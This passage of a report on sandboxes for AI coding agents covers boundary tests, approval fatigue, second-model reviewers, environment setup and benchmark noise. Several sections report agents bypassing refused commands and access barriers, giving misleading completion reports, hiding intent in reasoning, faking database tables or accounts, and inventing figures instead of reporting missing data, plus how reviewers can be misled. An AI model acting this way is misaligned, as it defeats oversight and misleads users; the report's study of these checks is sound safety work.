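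The type of missing data probably explains much of this difference. In the tests by Sethi and colleagues, the requested value was visibly absent or damaged, so a model that checked could notice. Half a sales table, however, looks like a complete, smaller table, so an agent can detect the gap only by comparing the result with something else, such as a separate row count.

Newer models appear to be more honest about broken tools. One OpenAI test gives the model a task that would normally need web search, but makes the search tool unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, Sol gave misleading final reports on coding tasks four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage it, so the ratios are better evidence of progress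 than of how often users will see the problem.

Anthropic tests its models with prompts that ask for an unavailable tool. Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing a result in 84.8% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 89.5%. Anthropic says the later Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it has completed a task.

### Permitted workarounds and overstepping

Overstepping, unlike a workaround, means going past a limit without permission. Agents have sometimes done this to finish a task, and both OpenAI and Anthropic report rare cases with their own models.

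The distinction can be hard to apply because a sandbox may allow things its owner would not want. Boundary-Bench's allowlist leaves out Hugging Face, but for one task the researchers' permitted solution gets the same model files from copies on GitHub. A company that had never added Hugging Face to its list would probably be happy with this, but one that blocked the site to keep unapproved models off its machines would not. The agent cannot tell from a bare 403 error which kind of company it is working for.

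Tests can score similar behaviour in opposite ways. Boundary-Bench rewards an agent for getting past a refused download by any route the sandbox permits. OpenAI's Respecting Warnings test starts just after a model in a work setting has met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error, and counts an attempt to get around the barrier as a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol made such attempts in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%.

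Sol also had one of the highest success rates under Boundary-Bench's strictest policy. Davidovich and colleagues did not test Astra, but a model that stops at barriers more often might finish fewer tasks in a sandbox while behaving more as its developers intend. To measure such a model's usefulness fairly, an experiment would need someone to answer the agent's requests.

Retrying a blocked command usually just wastes time after a bare network error, but it can count as overstepping if the agent has been clearly told not to. In Codex, a second model called Auto-review checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. When it refuses one, the refusal message includes an instruction not to try anything substantially similar. In the original version of an OpenAI test of this feature, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar command again,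 while Astra never tried to get around it.

Whether bypassing a restriction is a repair or a violation sometimes depends only on why the restriction exists. Kaynar and colleagues normally stopped agents from changing the permissions on a locked file. When they lifted this block on 24 tasks, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Changing the permissions would be a helpful repair if someone had locked the files by accident, but the agent would need to ask first if the lock was deliberate.

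Transcripts record what an agent did, but they are weak evidence of why it did it. Kaynar and colleagues had two AI judges sort 216 runs into categories such as "retry loop" and "drift", and the judges agreed on only 67% of them. They agreed on 94% when they only had to compare the final answer with the correct one. A model's written reasoning may not reveal its motives either. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so a transcript with no sign of bad intent is weaker evidence of good intent for Astra than for Sol.

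## What vendors report from sandboxes in daily use

A sandbox can make a coding agent more useful when the alternative is having a person approve each command. Anthropic and Cursor both report far fewer interruptions with their sandboxes, and tests and surveys suggest that many developers barely read the prompts a sandbox replaces. But neither company has published figures on whether sandboxed agents finish as many tasks. When a sandbox malfunctions, support staff sometimes advise users to turn it off.

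### How many interruptions a sandbox saves

Before OpenAI built a sandbox for Windows, Codex users there had to either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or turn on Full Access mode, in which the agent runs anything without asking. Wiesen describes both as poor options in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, and a sandbox gives users an option between the two.

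In October 2025, Anthropic first reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. When sandboxed agents do stop, it is usually to request internet access.

In the earlier example of constant approval, with 30 prompts at 10 seconds each, an 84% reduction leaves about five prompts and 48 seconds of the developer's time, while a 40% reduction leaves 18 prompts and three minutes. The two companies started from different baselines, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic's sandbox is better. Cursor's announcement of the feature, *Agent Sandboxing*, explains that users had already allowed broad groups of commands to run without asking, so there may have been fewer prompts left to remove.

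The sandboxed and unsandboxed groups in Cursor's comparison may also differ in their users and the work they do. In February 2026, about a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox. If developers with simple tasks left it on and those who deploy software to servers turned it off, sandboxed agents would stop less often even if the sandbox made no difference.

Fewer interruptions don't necessarily mean more finished work, because an agent that gives up on a blocked step without asking also interrupts the user less. To rule this out, the companies would have to publish success rates alongside their interruption figures.

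### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue, the habit of accepting prompts without reading them, makes manual approval less safe than it looks. The prompts still stop the agent from working while the user is away.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (spring 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% by August. These rates alone are weak evidence of fatigue, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

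A controlled test by Anthropic gives better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less careful. The fall from 17% to 5% could also be partly because people who click quickly get through more prompts. Still, even at the early rate, five in six testers approved the dangerous command.

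Independent researchers also found careless approval, though less of it. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate how careful they are in such surveys.

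Even a careful reader may not learn much from an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The paper analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking. These reports show that people do come to harm after turning the prompts off, but calculating the risk would require knowing how many sessions ran without them.

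Anthropic says that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Some users keep the prompts but write rules so broad that the prompts protect very little. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with `python`. Such a rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or start other programs.

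Since these users see few prompts, a sandbox would add protection for them but save them little time.

A sandbox could also change how carefully people read the remaining permission requests. If attention declines with the number of prompts, a developer who sees five a day should read them more carefully than one who sees fifty. But three of the practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said they paid less attention because the agent was in a controlled environment, and 82.2% of survey respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in one. That is risky when the agent asks to run a command outside the sandbox. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

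### How Cursor taught its agents about the sandbox

Many ordinary test and build commands need privileges that a simple sandbox would block, so Cursor had to change its harness as well as add the limits. Haugland describes the work in this order:

1. The developers rewrote the description of the shell tool to tell the model whether commands had file, Git or network access, and how to request more.
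2. They ran a few typical tasks, looked for unexpected behaviour, adjusted the prompt and ran the tasks again.
3. They compared agents with and without the sandbox on Cursor Bench, the company's internal benchmark.
4. They found that sandboxed agents often repeated a blocked command without asking for more access.
5. They changed the error messages to name the limit responsible and, in some cases, to suggest an escalation request.

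The agents then recovered from blocked commands much better, and their benchmark results improved "significantly". A buyer would want to see the comparison in step 3. Cursor has not published the scores, so it is unclear how much the sandbox initially reduced the agents' success or how much of that loss the new messages reversed.

The failure in step 4 resembles the repeated requests to refused addresses in Boundary-Bench, where the agents saw only a bare 403. An early version of OpenAI's Windows sandbox gave the agent even less information. Wiesen explains that it blocked the network by pointing programs to a proxy address where nothing was listening, and made Git connections over SSH fail at once. An agent would see an ordinary connection failure and might reasonably try again. OpenAI replaced this method with firewall rules because programs could ignore the proxy settings.

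Better messages help only if the harness recognises the failure. In March 2026, after Cursor had made its changes, a user wrote in the thread *Cursor agent is unable to run terminal commands* that the agent could not run a web application's tests and always reported "no local MySQL". The database was running in a Docker container, and the same command worked when pasted into a normal terminal. Cursor's staff replied that on macOS the sandbox blocks the local channel programs use to reach Docker. The tests also failed with the sandbox off, so this may not have been the only cause. Either way, the agent's report wrongly suggested that the database was missing and did not mention a blocked connection.

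Escalation requests also slow the agent, because it has to run the command twice. In *Cursor Puts itself in more restrictive Sandbox mode* (2026), a user describes commands that fail in the sandbox and usually work when the agent retries them outside it. The user asks what the sandbox is for if the agent can choose not to use it. When a person or a second model checks the retries, the sandbox still serves as a filter, since only the commands that fail in it go to review. If the retries run automatically, the sandbox slows the agent and provides almost no protection.

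### Why Anthropic moved Cowork's agent out of its virtual machine

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. Its users can't be expected to judge shell commands, so Anthropic isolated it more strictly than Claude Code. The first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and could access only the folders the user shared with it.

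Cowork's agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine. The loop is the part of the harness that sends the conversation to the model and carries out its tool calls. If the virtual machine failed to start, the loop did not start either, so Cowork was unusable and the agent could not tell the user what had gone wrong.

Anthropic moved the agent's loop to the user's own computer but still runs the agent's code inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine fails, the agent can now still answer and help find the fault. The company says the change had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. The original design had one security advantage over Claude Code's, because no program outside the sandbox could grant an exception.

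Anthropic also moved the local programs that connect Cowork to other software out of the virtual machine. Updates to the virtual machine had tended to break them, and some needed to connect to databases or other processes on the user's computer, which they could not do from inside.

The isolation also caused trouble for companies' security teams, because their attack-detection software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs of what happened there. Anthropic gives no figures for how often Cowork failed, but the case shows that a sandbox can reduce usefulness even when it refuses no legitimate actions, because it is another component that can break.

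### Letting a second model answer the requests

OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor have each added a second model that reviews actions in place of the user. In Codex, the sandbox itself stays the same. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened to the action | Number |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Ran outside it after the second model approved | 713 |
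| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent asked the user | 3 |

Having a person answer the requests would have caused 720 interruptions instead of three. The reported overall reduction is roughly 200-fold.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had also approved. This shows that it rarely blocks requests users would allow, but not that its decisions are right, since users approve nearly everything. In separate tests with artificial cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which the agent went too far on its own initiative. The authors also found ways to mislead it into approving commands and warn against treating it as a guarantee.

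In Anthropic's auto mode, launched in March 2026, a classifier model checks most shell commands and web requests before they run and either allows or blocks them. This mode does not depend on a sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the sandbox safe but "high-maintenance", because users have to configure it for each new capability. In the company's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

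A 0.4% rate of mistaken blocks adds up over a long session. If an agent takes 200 harmless actions and each has a 0.4% chance of being blocked, the chance of at least one mistaken block is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. Auto mode therefore tells the agent why an action was blocked and lets it try something else. It prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running unattended, the process ends instead, and the task may remain unfinished.

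In the test with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people approving commands by hand blocked 13.6%. However, Anthropic had acknowledged in its earlier article that auto mode is arguably worse than approval by hand for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Anthropic also says that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). This is the closest any of the three companies comes to measuring finished work. But developers who adopt auto mode may already be heavier users of agents, and a pull request can be trivial or rejected. The figure also concerns removing prompts, so it does not measure how a sandbox affects output.

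Cursor combines the two approaches by running shell commands in the sandbox where possible and sending other actions to a classifier. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. They add that some business customers previously had about 40% of actions blocked. The two block rates are not comparable, because the 4% excludes actions already handled by the sandbox or an allowlist.

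*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an independent experiment in which people supervised an agent through the same simulated day under different approval systems. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. An automated reviewer allowed eight actions, which removed 44% of the prompts, and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that overstepped. But participants explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions, according to Salerno and colleagues, who summarise the study.

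### Broken sandboxes and users who turn them off

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that a sandbox can safely replace prompts only if somebody has configured it correctly. Reports in Cursor's support forum show what happens when one fails for technical reasons:

- **Name resolution, April and May 2026.** In *Agent-shell sandbox DNS resolution broken*, an agent working on a remote Linux server could not look up internet addresses, even though the user had granted full network access. The sandbox was hiding a system file that Linux needs for the lookup. Cursor's staff reproduced the fault and suggested running commands outside the sandbox.
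- **Hanging commands, July 2026.** In *Sandboxed shell commands intermittently hang indefinitely*, even `echo`, which only prints text, sometimes never finished. Staff explained that the sandbox scans the project's files before each command and that the scan can stall when Docker shares those files with a container. They suggested disabling the sandbox or copying the project into the container's own storage.

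Users have made similar complaints about Google's Antigravity. In *Linux sandbox*, a user reports that the agent could no longer run commands after an update, although the same kind of isolation worked when the user set it up by hand.

In both Cursor cases, one suggested remedy was to turn off the sandbox, which would have left the user with less protection than before the fault. For the Docker problem, staff suggested allowing all network connections inside the sandbox, which also removes the network limit for every other command. One user in the name-resolution thread could not accept running outside the sandbox and set up a separate proxy, but had to configure it for each address the agent needed.

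Such reports can't show how often sandboxes fail, because people whose sandbox works have no reason to post. Some users also blame the sandbox for problems it didn't cause. In *Sandbox Network access*, from early 2026, a user complained that the network was blocked, but staff traced the problem to a bug that kept the agent on Windows from receiving the output of its commands.

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no independent count of how often developers switch their sandboxes off. Anthropic's figure of a quarter of sessions is about permission prompts, which are separate from the sandbox. Cursor's figure of a third of requests leaves two-thirds outside the sandbox, but some of those requests came from users who had never turned it on.

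Usage figures also depend on how a company presents the choice. In *Run mode not respected*, a user complained that approving a single command had changed the setting for all later ones. Cursor's staff confirmed that the approval window had a pre-ticked box that switched the user to Auto-review. Some people counted as users of such a mode may therefore never have chosen it.

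## The work of preparing an environment for each project and harness

A restricted sandbox is useful only if it already contains what the agent needs, and preparing it takes work that success rates and model bills don't include. Agents can now do most of this work themselves. In one large 2026 test, they got between 70% and 92% of projects running, depending on the language and operating system, for about $1.70 per project in model fees. But they had network access during setup. Once the sandbox is offline, a task that needs one new package can force the developer to prepare the environment again.

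### Why one image does not fit every project

Developers usually keep a prepared environment as an image, a saved copy of a filesystem with an operating system, programs and libraries. They can start any number of identical containers from it. One image can't serve every project, because projects have conflicting requirements. Old code may run only on an old version of Python that lacks features newer code uses. Projects also differ in their package managers and test frameworks, and some need system libraries or a running database.

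*RepoLaunch* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft system in which agents set up projects automatically. The agents choose from a list of base images, each with an operating system and the basic tools for one language. For Linux, the list includes nine versions of Python, five of the JavaScript runtime Node, and three releases of Ubuntu for C and C++. The agents also receive written instructions on each language's usual build and test tools. Success rates depended on these instructions because the models didn't know all the tools well enough.

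In *Multi-Docker-Eval*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 334 GitHub issues from 40 projects in nine languages. They ran the usual commands for each language in a stock image, such as `pip install` for Python or `cargo build` for Rust. This produced an environment ready for testing in only 20% of cases. Li and colleagues found that about a third of the projects that seemed to need only one command still ran into build or test errors.

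The problem is smaller for Python. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) argues that most Python projects need little from the operating system and can manage with a virtual environment, a private folder of packages for one project. These folders aren't fully portable, though. Yang and colleagues had to mount each one at the exact path where they created it, because its scripts contain that path.

### What each harness and operating system adds

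A sandbox that suits the project may still stop the harness from working. For Boundary-Bench, Davidovich and colleagues had to allow each harness to contact its vendor's servers, such as api.anthropic.com for Claude Code or chatgpt.com for Codex. Each harness also needed a writable settings directory (`~/.claude` or `~/.codex`), since most of the home directory was read-only. The four harnesses came from four kinds of source, including an official installer and a list of Python packages.

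Freezing the harness version also caused a problem. The researchers kept Claude Code at version 2.1.206 so that results would be comparable, but that version did not recognise Opus 5, which Anthropic released later. Every request failed before the model could answer, so they used version 2.1.220 for Opus 5 only. A company that freezes its images would face the same choice between keeping its harness version and using a new model.

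The same restriction can require different work in different harnesses. Yang and colleagues could turn off Claude Code's editing tools with a setting, but with Codex they had to prohibit edits in the prompt and search the logs for violations. The search could find calls to the patch tool but not equivalent edits made through the shell. This method was good enough for a cost experiment, but a prompt instruction would be a poor way to protect files from an agent that might ignore it.

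Operating systems also have different isolation mechanisms. On macOS, a harness can use Seatbelt, which checks a program's actions against a written profile. Linux has Landlock, which limits the files and network ports a program can use, and seccomp, which filters its system calls. On Windows, a developer can run a Linux sandbox inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux virtual machine, or use a sandbox built for Windows, like OpenAI's. Someone who supports all three systems therefore has to write and test the same policy several times.

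Linux systems also differ from one another. Terminal-Bench's images use two versions of the standard C library, and a program compiled for one often won't run with the other. Davidovich and colleagues therefore compiled parts of their sandbox inside each container.

Windows took Li and colleagues more effort than Linux. They allowed agents 90 setup steps on Windows instead of 60, but the success rate was still 70.5%, lower than for any language on Linux, where the lowest was 72.1%, for Rust. None of the three coding harnesses they wanted to test on Windows supported Windows containers, so they wrote their own.

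### Preparing one project for offline work

Take the Python program from the first section, which reads dates from spreadsheets. A developer who wants an agent to work on it offline could prepare it like this:

1. Choose a Python version and write down the exact version of every package, including `openpyxl` and the packages it depends on.
2. With the network on, start a container, copy in the project, and install the packages and any system libraries. Also fetch any files that the tests download on first use.
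3. Run the tests and fix whatever is missing.
4. Save the container as an image.
5. Start a new container from the image with the network off, except for the harness's connection to its model, and run the tests again. A new failure at this point usually means that something still depends on a download.

Downloads are a common cause of failure in step 2. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built OpenSWE, a collection of 45,320 Python environments, and found that network timeouts were the most common cause of failed builds. They responded by preparing base images for eleven Python versions in advance and by keeping local copies of the projects so that builds no longer depended on GitHub.

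Step 3 matters because a successful installation doesn't prove that the project works. For PHP projects in *Multi-Docker-Eval*, agents submitted a finished environment in 46% of cases, but only 28% passed the benchmark's check. Agents often took installed packages as a sign that the tests would run. In RepoLaunch, a second agent checks that most of the project's tests pass. People reviewed 100 environments that this agent had accepted and found only two incomplete.

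Suppose the next task is to support the older `.xls` format, which `openpyxl` can't read. The usual package for this, `xlrd`, isn't in the image. The agent can add it to the list of packages and write code that uses it, but it can't run that code. It could also write its own reader, which would take far longer and probably work less well. Otherwise the developer has to add the package, repeat steps 2 to 5 and restart the task.

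A developer can avoid some of these rebuilds by allowing access to pypi.org or keeping a local store of approved packages. Access to pypi.org lets the agent install any package on the site, including a malicious one. A local store is safer, but somebody has to maintain it and guess which packages future tasks will need.

*Change2Task* (2026), a system that turns past code changes into tasks for agents, needed more computing time and storage for some types of task than for others. Its 500 bug-fix tasks shared 116 prepared environments and took 1.06 hours of computing time and 0.99 GB of storage per task. The 100 tasks that moved code to a new programming interface each needed a separate environment, and took 2.75 hours and 4.06 GB per task.

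### Rewriting solutions to fit a policy

When the sandbox policy can't be changed, somebody may have to change the solution instead. Davidovich and colleagues changed the solutions to 32 Terminal-Bench tasks to show that agents could still solve the tasks under the strictest policy. Four examples show how much the work varied.

| Task | Why the original solution failed | What the researchers did instead |
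|---|---|---|
| `log-summary-date-ranges` | It installs basic tools from a blocked server | Left out the installation, which the task didn't need |
| `fix-git` | Git needs the name of the person making a merge, and the usual settings file is read-only | Gave Git a home directory in the workspace and set the name there |
| `pytorch-model-cli` | It downloads PyTorch and a C compiler from blocked servers | Read the model's weights with Python's built-in tools and used a compiler available from PyPI |
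| `configure-git-webserver` | It creates a user account and runs a login server as root | Wrote a login server in Python that accepts the expected user without an account |

At least five of the 32 solutions skip an unnecessary installation, and an agent could find such a shortcut fairly easily. The web server task is much harder to adapt, because almost every part of the usual approach needs administrator rights. The twelve bundles solved the task in 58.3% of runs under the open baseline and 19.4% under the strictest policy.

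Adapted solutions can also be wrong without failing. The researchers' first solution for `financial-document-processor` did not perform the text recognition the task requires, so they had to replace it. In ordinary work, a developer facing a task like the web server would usually do better to grant an exception than to build a custom login server that somebody then has to maintain.

### What environments cost in bulk

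Researchers who train and test agents need thousands of environments, so they have the best figures on cost. OpenSWE's 45,320 environments cost $891,000 to build, or about $20 each. Building them took 64 machines roughly two weeks, or almost half an hour of machine time per environment (64 × 14 × 24 ÷ 45,320 ≈ 0.47 hours).

The $1.70 for RepoLaunch is much lower partly because it covers only the model fees for one attempt. OpenSWE also started from about 572,000 proposed code changes, so its cost probably includes many candidates that never became environments. Neither figure includes the human work of building the system, and five people spent a year refining RepoLaunch.

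Sharing environments between tasks saves less money than one might expect. *Change2Task* compares the cost of 900 tasks with separate and shared environments:

| | Separate | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $1,080 | $450 |
| Storage | $270 | $78 |
| Automation and models | $567 | $1,183 |
| Total | $1,917 | $1,710 |

Sharing cut the computing bill by 58% and the storage bill by 71%, but it more than doubled spending on automation and models, so the total fell by only 11%.

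Storage can still determine whether a collection of tasks is practical to use. *SWE-MiniSandbox* reports that SWE-Gym has about 2,400 manually configured tasks, each with its own image, which take up 6 TB in total. SWE-smith has 50,000 tasks but lets many of them share an image and needs only 295 GB, or about 6 MB per task compared with SWE-Gym's 2.5 GB.

A finished environment may also stop working when it is moved to another machine. Fu, Wu and colleagues tried to reuse 21,300 environments from an earlier collection, SWE-rebench. They had to drop about 2,500 (12%) because some could not run the known correct fix on their machines.

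### How often agents can do the setup

Several benchmarks test agents on setup alone. *DeployBench* (2026) describes two of them. SetupBench starts agents in a Linux sandbox and checks the result with a fixed command, and EnvBench covers Python and languages that run on the Java platform. *SetupX* (2026) selected 100 Python projects from EnvBench and used trial runs to rate 44 as easy, 37 as medium and 19 as hard.

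The next table compares success rates by language in two broader tests. The first column gives the average for ten models from 2025. The second gives RepoLaunch's results, mostly with GPT-5, although its Python figure comes from an older version of the system.

| Language | *Multi-Docker-Eval* | *RepoLaunch* | Common difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 54.5% | 72.3% | Few, thanks to standard package and test tools |
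| JavaScript | 41.4% | 89.0% | Many different test frameworks |
| Python | 37.0% | 76.2% | Packages that rely on compiled libraries |
| PHP | 27.6% | Not tested | Tests that don't run after installation |
| Rust | 15.9% | 72.1% | System libraries, compilers and exact versions |
| C++ | 11.4% | 82.4% (with C) | System libraries, compilers and exact versions |
| Java | 10.8% | 78.0% | System libraries, compilers and exact versions |

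The two tests differ on which languages are hard. Go comes first in one and near the bottom in the other, so the choice of projects and the definition of success seem to matter at least as much as the language. C and C++ were the most expensive for RepoLaunch despite the high success rate. *EnvPilot* (2026), a system that reuses lessons from earlier setups, cites the same variety of compilers and build tools as a reason that applying a lesson from one C++ project to another is risky.

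The 2025 evaluation was also harder, because agents had to write a test that reproduced a reported bug. On average, 36% of attempts failed because the image did not build, 18% because the agent produced no usable test script, and 13% because the test passed on the faulty code. Another 3% failed because a package was missing when the test ran. If every script had worked, the average success rate could have risen from 31% to at most about 61%, still below RepoLaunch's result for any language.

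An older version of RepoLaunch succeeded in only 9% of cases in the 2025 test. It had half as many setup steps, different models and the stricter definition of success, so the rise to 78% in the 2026 paper doesn't measure progress alone. But better models do help. On a separate set of 152 tasks, RepoLaunch built 79.6% of environments with its usual model and 90.8% with Claude Sonnet 5.

In the 2026 test, the main causes of failure were commands that ran out of time or memory and test suites that would not run. Each command had a 30-minute limit, and Li and colleagues expect that more time and computing power would fix most of the time and memory failures. A sandbox with tight resource limits could therefore stop an agent from preparing a large project even with full network access.

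Results for Repo2Run, an agent for Python projects, depend heavily on how success is defined. Fu, Liu and colleagues cite a success rate of 86%. Li and colleagues consider Repo2Run's original standard too lax because it required only that the tests could be loaded. When they required more than half the tests to pass, RepoLaunch did 18% better than Repo2Run. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) counts images that build, and by that measure Repo2Run succeeded on 147 of 200 projects and Claude Code on 171.

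That result for Claude Code suggests that many developers don't need a specialised setup tool. The best specialised system in the comparison built 180 images, but they averaged 3.3 GB, while Claude Code's averaged 1.0 GB. The specialised system installed compilers in 139 of the 200 projects and rarely deleted downloaded files. The leftover files are waste, but an offline agent may need the compilers to rebuild the project after a change.

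### Cursor's automatic setup

Cursor uses agents to prepare environments for training its own models. In May 2026, Jain, Warner and Zhai, in *Bootstrapping Composer with autoinstall*, described a process with two stages:

1. One agent reads the project and proposes ten commands that should work in a correct environment, with a description of the expected output.
2. A second agent receives three of these commands and tries to make them work. If any of them fails or gives the wrong output, the second stage starts again. After five failed attempts, Cursor discards the environment.

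The agent that does the setup doesn't choose its own checks, so it can't pick three easy ones. But it can replace missing parts with imitations. Cursor's agents create placeholder images, fake database tables and stand-ins for online storage. For Celo, a large blockchain project, the agent failed to start a small test application on its first attempt, but succeeded on the second by inventing a user account.

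Imitations are often good enough for training, where the aim is to give the model a problem it can work on. They are riskier in a developer's own project, where a query may work on a fake table and fail on the real one, so the developer needs to know which parts are fake. Cursor doesn't say how many projects pass the process. It offers a similar setup feature to users of its cloud agents.

### Repairs in the middle of a task

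If nobody has prepared the environment, the agent has to repair it while doing the job. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues tested this in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (June 2026). They gave Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.3-Codex) the data and code from 54 published papers and asked 221 questions about the results. Both agents worked in sandboxes without web search but could install packages.

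The researchers had already run the code and kept only results they could reproduce, apart from ten questions whose data was missing. Even so, many projects lacked packages, referred to folders on the original author's computer, or used functions missing from newer package versions. Some required Stata, a commercial statistics program, which wasn't installed.

Claude Code answered 93.4% of the questions correctly and Codex 62.1%, but they were given different prompts. With the prompt written for Claude Code, Codex averaged 47.2%, so the fair comparison is a gap of 46 points. The researchers then gave Codex a longer prompt with much more detailed instructions, which included replacing fixed file paths, resolving version conflicts and converting Stata code to R. Nobody tested Claude Code with that prompt.

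Claude Code's repairs were also partly prompted. It had instructions to install required dependencies and record any fixes, but none on how to deal with broken paths or incompatible versions. It resolved these problems in every run. Even with the longer prompt, Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of questions. The share was 38.9% for Stata projects, 25% for Python and 9.6% for R.

Another part of the study suggests that Codex often gave up on repairs it could have made. When the researchers supplied the original papers and asked for results that matched them as closely as possible, Codex's failure rate fell to 0.5% and its accuracy rose to 74.1%. When they supplied the papers without that request, the failure rate was still 12.2%.

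The same request made both agents less likely to report missing data. Ten questions could not be answered from the files, so the correct response was "No Data". Both agents gave that response every time in the main test, but when pressed to match the papers, Claude Code gave it 70% of the time and Codex 60%. Otherwise, they gave plausible numbers taken from the papers.

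## What restrictions do to measurements of capability

A coding agent's benchmark score can be too low or too high depending on what its sandbox restricts. Tight memory limits, blocked downloads and faulty verifiers make a model fail tasks it can do, while an open network lets agents copy published answers. In one set of tests by Anthropic, memory and processor limits alone changed the success rate by six percentage points. Evaluators should correct for some of these effects, but buyers may need to know about others.

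### Three questions behind one score

People use a benchmark score to answer three different questions:

- What can the model do with ample access, time and computing power?
- How well does a particular bundle work under a particular policy?
- Did the containers, the network and the verifier work as intended?

An evaluator assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack wants to know its capability with ample access, because an attacker won't keep the evaluator's sandbox. A company choosing an agent for its own locked-down machines wants to know how useful the agent is under those restrictions, and both assessments need working test equipment.

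Suppose an agent fails because its container runs out of memory. If developers will use containers of the same size, the failure should count against the combination of agent and container. It is poor evidence about the agent's capability if a few more gigabytes would have let it finish. If the evaluator set the limit by mistake, the run is useless for judging either the combination or the agent's capability.

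### When more memory starts to change the test

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how much such limits matter. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a maximum above which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the amount specified for each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, so even a brief spike in memory use could end a run. It then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks at six settings, from strict enforcement of the specified resources to no cap.

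| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| As specified | 5.8% | |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, possibly by chance |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Providing up to about three times the specified resources mainly prevented crashes. The success rate hardly changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.

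Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4 points. Even if every run that no longer crashed had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the gain. The rest came from agents using approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

The task `bn-fit-modify` shows how this happens. The agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing several large Python data science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code. Other models implement the mathematics with Python's standard library, which takes far less memory. A tight limit therefore favors models that tend to use less memory, although both kinds may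 understand the statistics equally well.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that the success rate was 1.54 percentage points higher with five times the baseline memory. The company advises being sceptical of any leaderboard gap below 3 percentage points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

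Memory limits could also exaggerate the effect of a security policy. Anthropic names `compile-compcert` and `rstan-to-pystan` as tasks on which agents did better with more memory. Both are among the 32 tasks in Boundary-Bench whose standard solution broke under the strictest policy. Davidovich and colleagues kept each task's specified memory under every policy, but an agent that can't install a tool may have to build it from source, which can take more memory. Agents might regain some of the lost success in a container with more memory and the same restrictions, but nobody seems to have tested this.

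### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 reset its limits

In August 2026, the Terminal-Bench team recalibrated its limits using Anthropic's method of running tasks with generous resources and then choosing settings that did not affect the scores. Every task in version 4.0 has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. These changes make the score a better measure of what a model can do with ample resources.

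Longer time limits would also change the measured effect of a sandbox. Timeouts made up 59% of the additional failures on solvable tasks in Boundary-Bench. With eight hours per task, some of those runs would probably succeed and others would fail later, after spending more money. The same policy would then appear to reduce the success rate less and increase spending more.

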